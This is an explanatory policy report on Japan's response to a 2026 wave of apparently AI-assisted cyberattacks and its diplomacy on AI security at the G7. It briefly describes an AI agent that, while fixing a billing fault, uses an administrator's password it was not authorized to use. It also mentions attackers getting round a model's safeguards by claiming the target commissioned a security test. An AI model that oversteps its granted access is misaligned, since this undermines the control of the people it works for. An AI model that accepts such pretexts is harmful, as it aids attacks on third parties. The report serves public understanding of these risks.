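Most of the measures would help against intruders whether or not they use AI. These include patching software promptly, deleting unneeded data, preserving logs, using chip-based identity checks and advising victims. The government will therefore have wasted little of this effort even if AI turns out to have played a small part in the rise.

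The usefulness of a few measures depends on AI's role in the attacks. The AI-assisted checks, for example, are more useful if attackers are using models to find flaws specific to each site. The 2 billion yen for these checks goes to systems of government and similar bodies, and the communications ministry is to organize similar help for local authorities. Businesses will have to rely mainly on the top gun team and the security companies it trains.

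Takaichi also cited AI in calling for faster reporting, saying the government had to keep up with the speed of attacks in the AI era. She wants the cybersecurity office to hear of an attack on an infrastructure operator within hours, or at least on the same day, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026). The draft guidance from July had allowed three to five days for the first report of an intrusion. An operator that has just lost its systems will know very little after three hours, so early reports can help other targets only if the government accepts them with most of the details missing.

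None of these measures controls which AI models an attacker can use. Most leading AI developers are abroad, and the May package, the June draft and the November package all included plans to work with them.

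## How Japan took the attacks to the G7

Japan needs help from other governments to reach AI developers and attackers abroad. One place it can ask is the G7, in which Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United States and the European Union coordinate policy. The G7 cannot pass laws. Its leaders and ministers agree on texts, and each government then decides what to do at home. France held the presidency in 2026 and chaired the meetings.

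Japanese ministers discussed AI and security in general terms at those meetings. No available account shows them mentioning the breaches at Times Car, GMO or any other Japanese company.

### Paris and Évian

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, more than a month before leaks in Japan began to climb. In the *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), they recognized that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and that AI systems themselves have design flaws and vulnerabilities. They planned further talks on making AI risk assessments easier to compare and on detecting AI-generated content, partly to prevent fraud, but neither would do much to stop someone from copying a customer database from a web system.

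Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister at the communications ministry, represented Japan at the G7 digital and technology ministers' meeting. She wanted more developing countries to support the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 framework on advanced AI that Japan started in 2023, and more small businesses to join it. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) records no request from her about cyberattacks.

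The ministers also praised AI "openness", which includes publishing models for others to run and adapt, while noting that it has risks to manage. Sejiyama later suspected that the attackers in Japan were using such models. The ministers' position is still defensible, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines to check its code for flaws without sending the code to a foreign provider.

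The G7 leaders met in Évian from 15 to 17 June. Their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks further with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. It asked the G7's financial cyber experts to share more information in light of recent developments in frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies.

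A document on Cybersecitalia (2026), apparently a June declaration by the G7's cybersecurity working group, warned more bluntly that attackers were already using generative AI in attacks. It also referred to the G7's guidance on a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of the components inside a system. A similar inventory of ordinary software would have helped operators in Japan on 21 October, when they spent the day working out whether their systems ran PHP.

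### "Trusted partners"

The summit's most contentious AI question was who could use the best American models. The week before, President Donald Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. In response, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies outside the United States use such models to strengthen their cyber defenses, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by techpartner.news.

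Japan had an interest in the scheme. Its May package for infrastructure operators was a response to Claude Mythos. A Japanese bank without access to a similar model would have to search its systems for flaws with a weaker one, while an attacker might obtain the stronger model illegally.

The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But the government that cut off access could do so again. Li (2026) argues in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* that the G7's debate had moved from safety pledges to who can use the strongest systems and who can switch them off.

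The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral joined the G7 leaders for lunch on 17 June. It was the first such G7 session to include company founders and chief executives, according to the G7 Research Group (2026). President Emmanuel Macron called for "better regulation" and warned of democracies failing to cooperate, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Prime Minister Takaichi described AI as an engine of growth and stressed the need to address its risks and build a "trustworthy" framework, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

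The leaders' statement on growth does not mention the "trusted partners" scheme, and nothing in the accounts of the October meeting suggests that the digital ministers settled it there.

### The meeting of 20 October

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. Reports of unauthorized access in Japan had jumped that month, and GMO's security arm had announced its findings on the AI tool Artex the day before.

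France's minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the meeting, which followed up on Paris and Évian and covered AI security and the protection of young people online. The G7 members and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that supports the G7's AI work, discussed AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the session on young people. South Korea was absent from the security discussion although an attacker had used Artex against its financial firms too.

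Akinai's article of 22 October gives the fullest account of the security session, drawing on the communications ministry's summary and its provisional translation of the chair's statement. A chair's statement is a summary issued by the country presiding over a meeting, and it binds the other members less than the declaration they had jointly adopted in May. The wording reflects this, for example where the French presidency, rather than the members jointly, recognized the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global".

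#### Two kinds of risk

The chair divided the risks of frontier models into risks from the models themselves and risks from people who misuse them.

Problems with the models themselves include cybersecurity weaknesses and unintended behavior that could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably stop or correct a system. For example, an AI agent told to fix a fault in a company's billing system might use an administrator's password it was not authorized to use, which would be a security incident even though nobody intended an attack.

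The chair named two areas of deliberate misuse: malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The suspected use of AI against Japanese companies would come under the first. The May declaration had already named both, so the main addition in October was the explicit warning about loss of control.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can reduce unintended behavior by changing how it trains and tests a model. Those changes do little to stop a criminal who deliberately uses the model for an attack, and who may tell it that the target is a customer that has commissioned a security test.

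#### Measures before and after release

The ministers discussed how developers could identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life, including before it goes on the market and while it is in use, but they imposed no requirements on developers.

Before release, for instance, a developer can test a model's hacking ability and offer a dangerous model only to selected users. After release, the developer can look for suspicious requests and close accounts.

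Developers of open-weight models have to take most of the useful measures before release, because they have no control over private copies afterwards. If Sejiyama is right about the attackers' choice of models, monitoring by commercial AI companies would have missed much of the activity in Japan.

#### Sharing information about incidents

The chair said that G7 members needed to coordinate how they identify, understand and share information about the risks and incidents associated with frontier models. This part of the statement came closest to what Japan needed in October, because an attacker who uses an AI tool against a bank in one country often leaves traces that would help a bank in another.

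Akinai's account mentions no deadline, common reporting form or definition of an incident. Whether such a promise works depends on those details. Japan's own reporting rules specify who must report, which incidents count and how many days they have, and companies still found them hard to follow in a crisis.

The chair preferred existing bodies to a new institution. The statement listed an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, several standards organizations, the OECD's working party on AI governance, and the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. Developers and independent experts would contribute voluntarily.

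In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organization, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Communist Party lawmakers in Japan went further and asked their government to urge other countries to pause or ban development of cutting-edge AI. The G7 ministers did not take up that idea, according to Akinai.

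#### Four channels and a possible fifth

Part of the G7's difficulty is that several of its groups already deal with cyberattacks. In a footnote, the chair listed four existing channels.

| Channel | Who takes part or which track it belongs to |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Not described in the footnote; its name matches the digital ministers' track |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centers |
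| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministers' track; named after the site of Japan's 2016 summit |

If an AI developer discovered a hostile government using its model to find flaws in software that banks across the G7 rely on, the digital group would want to know how the attackers got around the model's safeguards. Cybersecurity agencies would need the technical details to warn software users. Finance ministries would worry about payments, and foreign ministries about how to respond to the government responsible. Each group could do its job well and still leave the others uninformed for days.

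The members therefore considered creating a dedicated high-level group, but did not decide to do so. The group would help the channels coordinate, including when a serious and fast-moving development involves several of them. According to the statement, it was one of several possible ways to improve coordination that members had been "able to consider".

Akinai points out that Japan's communications ministry covers only one of the four channels, so Japan would have to decide in advance how its ministries would work together in the new group.

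### What Fujii told the meeting

Hisayuki Fujii, the communications minister, represented Japan. He told the other ministers that deepening the G7's discussion of frontier models was very important. He described the Hiroshima AI Process as a common foundation for governing AI internationally and said it had to respond quickly to new risks and technical progress.

He then made three offers:

- to cooperate with other G7 countries, the OECD and others on safety, including risk assessment and information sharing;
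- to spread the G7's values through the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process;
- to work with like-minded countries and the Global South on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI".

The offer to share information is directly relevant to cyberattacks, while the other two are mainly diplomatic. They could help in the long run if more governments came to expect the same conduct from AI developers, but they did not help Japanese retailers whose customer lists had already been taken.

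Neither his remarks in Akinai's account nor the passages from the chair's statement refer to the wave of intrusions. The passages treat malicious cyber activity as a general risk. Akinai's article does not connect the meeting with the breaches either. The idea that Japan raised its autumn attacks with the G7 on 20 October therefore rests on the timing and on how politicians and the press in Japan were describing the attacks.

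On 13 October, Takuya Hirai, who heads the ruling party's AI and digital society headquarters, said it was extremely likely that attackers had used AI in the recent cases. The group had just questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about AI-assisted attacks, according to Akinai's *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合* (2026).

Fujii's ministry came close to saying the same on 16 October, when it announced an expert panel on protecting telecoms data in "the frontier AI era", prompted by large leaks at telecoms companies. Akinai's *通信事業のデータ保護、総務省が検討会* (2026) reports that the ministry scheduled the panel's first meeting for 22 October, two days after the G7 session, and expected conclusions around the summer of 2027. The ministry evidently saw frontier AI and data leaks as related, but its public account of what Fujii told the G7 did not mention the leaks.

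The omission may not mean much. Ministry summaries are short, and Fujii could have raised the intrusions without the ministry recording it. He also had reason to be cautious, because he did not have enough evidence to tell foreign governments that AI had caused the attacks. The Artex findings were only a day old, and the Japanese police did not order a joint investigation of the leaks until November.

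### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, as developers were rapidly releasing new generative AI models. That autumn, the G7 agreed on a voluntary international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its measures include looking for patterns of misuse after release, protecting models from theft and sharing information about incidents.

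The reporting framework lets outsiders see how developers say they follow the code. Developers answer a standard set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website, where governments and corporate customers can compare them. A developer might describe how it tests a new model's hacking ability and what it does when it finds someone using the model for crime.

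The framework opened in February 2025, and 19 organizations submitted answers that April. When version 2.0 appeared on 2 October 2026, 31 had submitted answers for it. Japan, which created the process, had seven organizations in both rounds, while the number from other countries doubled from 12 to 24. Horiuchi had wanted more small businesses to take part, but the totals do not show how many did.

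Supporting governments belong to a Friends Group, which began in May 2024 and had 70 members by August 2026, including the European Union. A separate Partners' Community of companies and international organizations had 52 members in October. These numbers measure diplomatic support better than they measure safety. As Akinai notes, a larger Friends Group doesn't by itself lead more developers to report.

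The project matters to Takaichi personally. In a message to the Friends Group's meeting in March 2026, she recalled that as communications minister in 2016 she had proposed international talks on principles for AI development at a G7 meeting in Japan. She also listed information security among the risks that countries should minimize. Her interest in the subject began well before the rise in intrusions that autumn.

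The framework's main limitation for stopping attacks is its speed. Developers published two rounds of answers about 18 months apart, which is frequent enough for comparing company policies but too slow for warning hospitals about a technique attackers have just started using. Any early warning would have to come from the separate incident sharing that the chair called for on 20 October.

### The finance ministers' exercises

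The finance ministers had more definite plans. They met central bank governors in Bangkok on 15 October, and the next day Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis and decide what each would do. The ministers had not announced a date for the exercises.

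Such exercises are worthwhile especially because AI can shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and because many financial firms depend on the same suppliers. Suppose officials learn that an intruder has entered a company that hosts trading software for customers of several brokers. They don't know whether the trades placed overnight are real. One regulator wants to suspend the service, while another fears that doing so will trap customers in losing positions. An exercise can reveal, before a real attack, that nobody knows who has the authority to decide.

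Something similar happened in Japan within days, in the attack on GMO's service for currency traders. That case can't have prompted the G7's plan, because Katayama announced the exercises three days before a customer reported suspicious trades to GMO.

On 18 May, the Cyber Expert Group completed a simulation of a large cyberattack that crossed G7 borders. In October 2025, the group had encouraged governments to monitor AI-related cyber risks and work on them with companies and researchers (G7 CEG, 2025). The new exercises would center on AI.

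An exercise for central banks would do little for companies outside finance. Times Car and the other retailers and service companies that lost customer data have no obvious role in one, though the lessons about shared suppliers would also apply to them.

### The foreign ministers and North Korea

At their meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November, the G7's foreign ministers stressed the need for coordinated responses to North Korean cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026). In late October, the FBI had announced that North Korea was involved in the loss of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That is roughly 20 times what North Korean hackers took from Japan's DMM Bitcoin in 2024.

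Stolen cryptocurrency is a good subject for joint action because, unlike a copied customer list, it can sometimes be frozen. The thieves usually have to move it through exchanges in several countries, and any of those countries may be able to freeze part of it.

The available evidence doesn't show that the ministers' commitment was a response to the rise in attacks on Japanese companies. Nobody has established that North Koreans carried out the web-system thefts, and the Jiji report mentions neither those thefts nor AI.

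In the *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), the foreign ministers welcomed projects under the Tallinn Mechanism, through which donor countries coordinate help for Ukraine's civilian cyber defenses. Japan's published requests to the G7 that autumn were less concrete. For example, Japan did not ask other members to lend it investigators or equipment.

### Takaichi's appeal

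Takaichi made Japan's clearest public appeal for international cooperation on 9 November, three days after her ministers approved the emergency package. Speaking online to a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government, she said cutting-edge AI was creating new security challenges, including its use in cyberattacks and loss of control. She called cooperation essential because the effects cross borders, Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

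This is the closest the government's statements abroad came to what it was saying at home. On 6 November she had justified the package partly by citing AI-generated attacks, and now she mentioned AI-assisted attacks to an international audience. But Jiji does not report her mentioning the Japanese breaches, and it does not describe the meeting as a G7 event.

She also said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary, Macron had already welcomed that aim in a joint statement on AI, in which Japan and France agreed to start a high-level dialogue and cooperate more closely on the security risks of AI models. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催* (2026) that officials from the two countries had also discussed AI security in Tokyo on 5 November, at the first of their regular meetings in almost two years.

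Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi did not sign the final document of the 9 November meeting, which is puzzling given that good relationship. According to its headline, she called for more AI security but did not agree to international rules. Jiji's article does not mention a final document.

If Ziegler is right, the decision somewhat weakens her appeal, since other governments will judge Japan partly by what it is willing to sign. It doesn't show that she opposes international rules in general. Governments decline to sign such texts for many reasons, such as because they object to a single paragraph, lack time to consult ministries or want to stay close to an ally that isn't signing. It is unclear which of these applied, if any.

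### Requests and results

Japan got a good deal of what it asked for on paper, largely because most of its requests concerned principles and existing forums.

| What Japan sought or offered | Result | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| More participation in the Hiroshima AI Process (29 May) | Ministers praised the revised framework and welcomed the Friends Group's expansion | More Japanese developers; participation by small businesses |
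| A Hiroshima AI Process that responds quickly to new risks (20 October) | The chair named its reporting framework among the existing work the G7 could use | How a voluntary framework with infrequent reports would do this |
| Cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing (20 October) | The chair called for a coordinated approach | What members share, with whom and how fast |
| International cooperation on AI security (9 November) | A final document that Takaichi reportedly did not sign | Her reasons |
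| An AI summit in Japan (repeated on 9 November) | Macron's support | The date |

Akinai sees the Hiroshima AI Process's place in the chair's statement as Japan's main gain. If the G7 had decided to build a new institution, its members would have had to compete over who would design and lead it. By relying on existing work, they kept Japan's framework at the center of the discussion, and Japan can bring it to future meetings unchanged.

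The framework's status is a diplomatic success but a weak answer to the attacks, since it did nothing for a company that lost its customer data in October. The G7 could best help Japanese security through faster warnings and reliable access to strong defensive models. But members had agreed only that they needed to coordinate on information, and neither the June summit nor the October meeting produced a published agreement on the "trusted partners" idea.

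Some of the help Japan needed was also outside the digital ministers' control. To find out who took the customer lists, investigators may need records from a server in one country and an AI company in another, and getting them is normally police work. Since the 1990s, G7 members have had a round-the-clock network of police contacts through which one country can ask another to preserve computer data before someone deletes it. A quick request through that network could help a single investigation more than a ministerial statement.

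### Voluntary reporting and early warning

A strong objection to relying on the Hiroshima AI Process is that the developers most willing to fill in the OECD's questionnaire are likely to be the ones that already take misuse seriously. Their reports don't restrain a developer that stays outside the framework or a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model. Attackers have also used commercial products from companies that try to detect misuse, so even a careful developer's policies may not prevent it.

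Under mandatory reporting, developers in G7 countries could no longer stay silent, and governments could check their reports. But criminals could still use open-weight models and services based outside the G7. The G7 also can't impose the requirement itself, so each member would have to write it into law.

The better argument for reporting is that developers can see attacks across many victims. When attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations in September 2025, each victim could at best have noticed an intruder in its own network, while Anthropic could see that a single campaign was targeting all of them. If a developer quickly passes the targets and methods to a government, and that government warns the others, some companies can fix the vulnerability before anyone tries to exploit it in their systems.

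A warning's value depends largely on how quickly it is passed on. If attackers use a new technique against a Canadian bank on Monday and a Japanese one on Thursday, the Japanese bank has about two days to prepare, provided the Canadian authorities learn of the first attack that evening and share the details on Tuesday. But if the Canadian bank takes three days to tell its own government, as Japan's draft guidance for infrastructure operators would have allowed, the Japanese bank receives the warning during the attack or after it. Takaichi's demand for reports within hours could therefore matter abroad as well as in Japan.

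The G7 is a small group of governments that largely trust each other, which is its main advantage, but a group that small can leave out the neighbor with the most relevant evidence. South Korea is not a member. If its investigators learned how attackers were using Artex before the tool appeared in Japan, a direct exchange between the two countries would have been more useful to Japan than a discussion among G7 members. It isn't clear which country's companies were attacked first.

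Wider sharing is also risky, because details of an unpatched flaw are as useful to attackers as to defenders. In the PHP case, the flaws' reference numbers were circulating online before the patches came out. Sharing details of a flaw with eight governments and their critical companies creates many more places from which those details can leak. Agencies should sometimes share only signs of an attack, such as the addresses it comes from, and withhold details of the flaw until a patch is ready.

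The same case partly supports wider access to defensive AI. OpenAI and Calif reported the flaws to PHP's developers 71 days before the patches came out and more than two months before the earliest known attempted attack. Without those reports, attackers might have found the flaws first. But most of the 71 days went into deciding on and preparing a fix, and a bank in a "trusted partners" scheme would have had to wait for the patch like everyone else.

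Access to a better model would help most with flaws that a company can repair by itself, such as an API that returns another customer's address. Sejiyama and his colleagues thought that attackers were searching for these flaws. A retailer could find them first by testing its own site, but it would need staff to repair them. A better model might have done little for GMO, which had not dealt adequately with the weaknesses it already knew about.

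The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will chair any further discussion of a high-level group. Its government has already shown that it can cut off foreign users' access to the models that other members want for their defenses.
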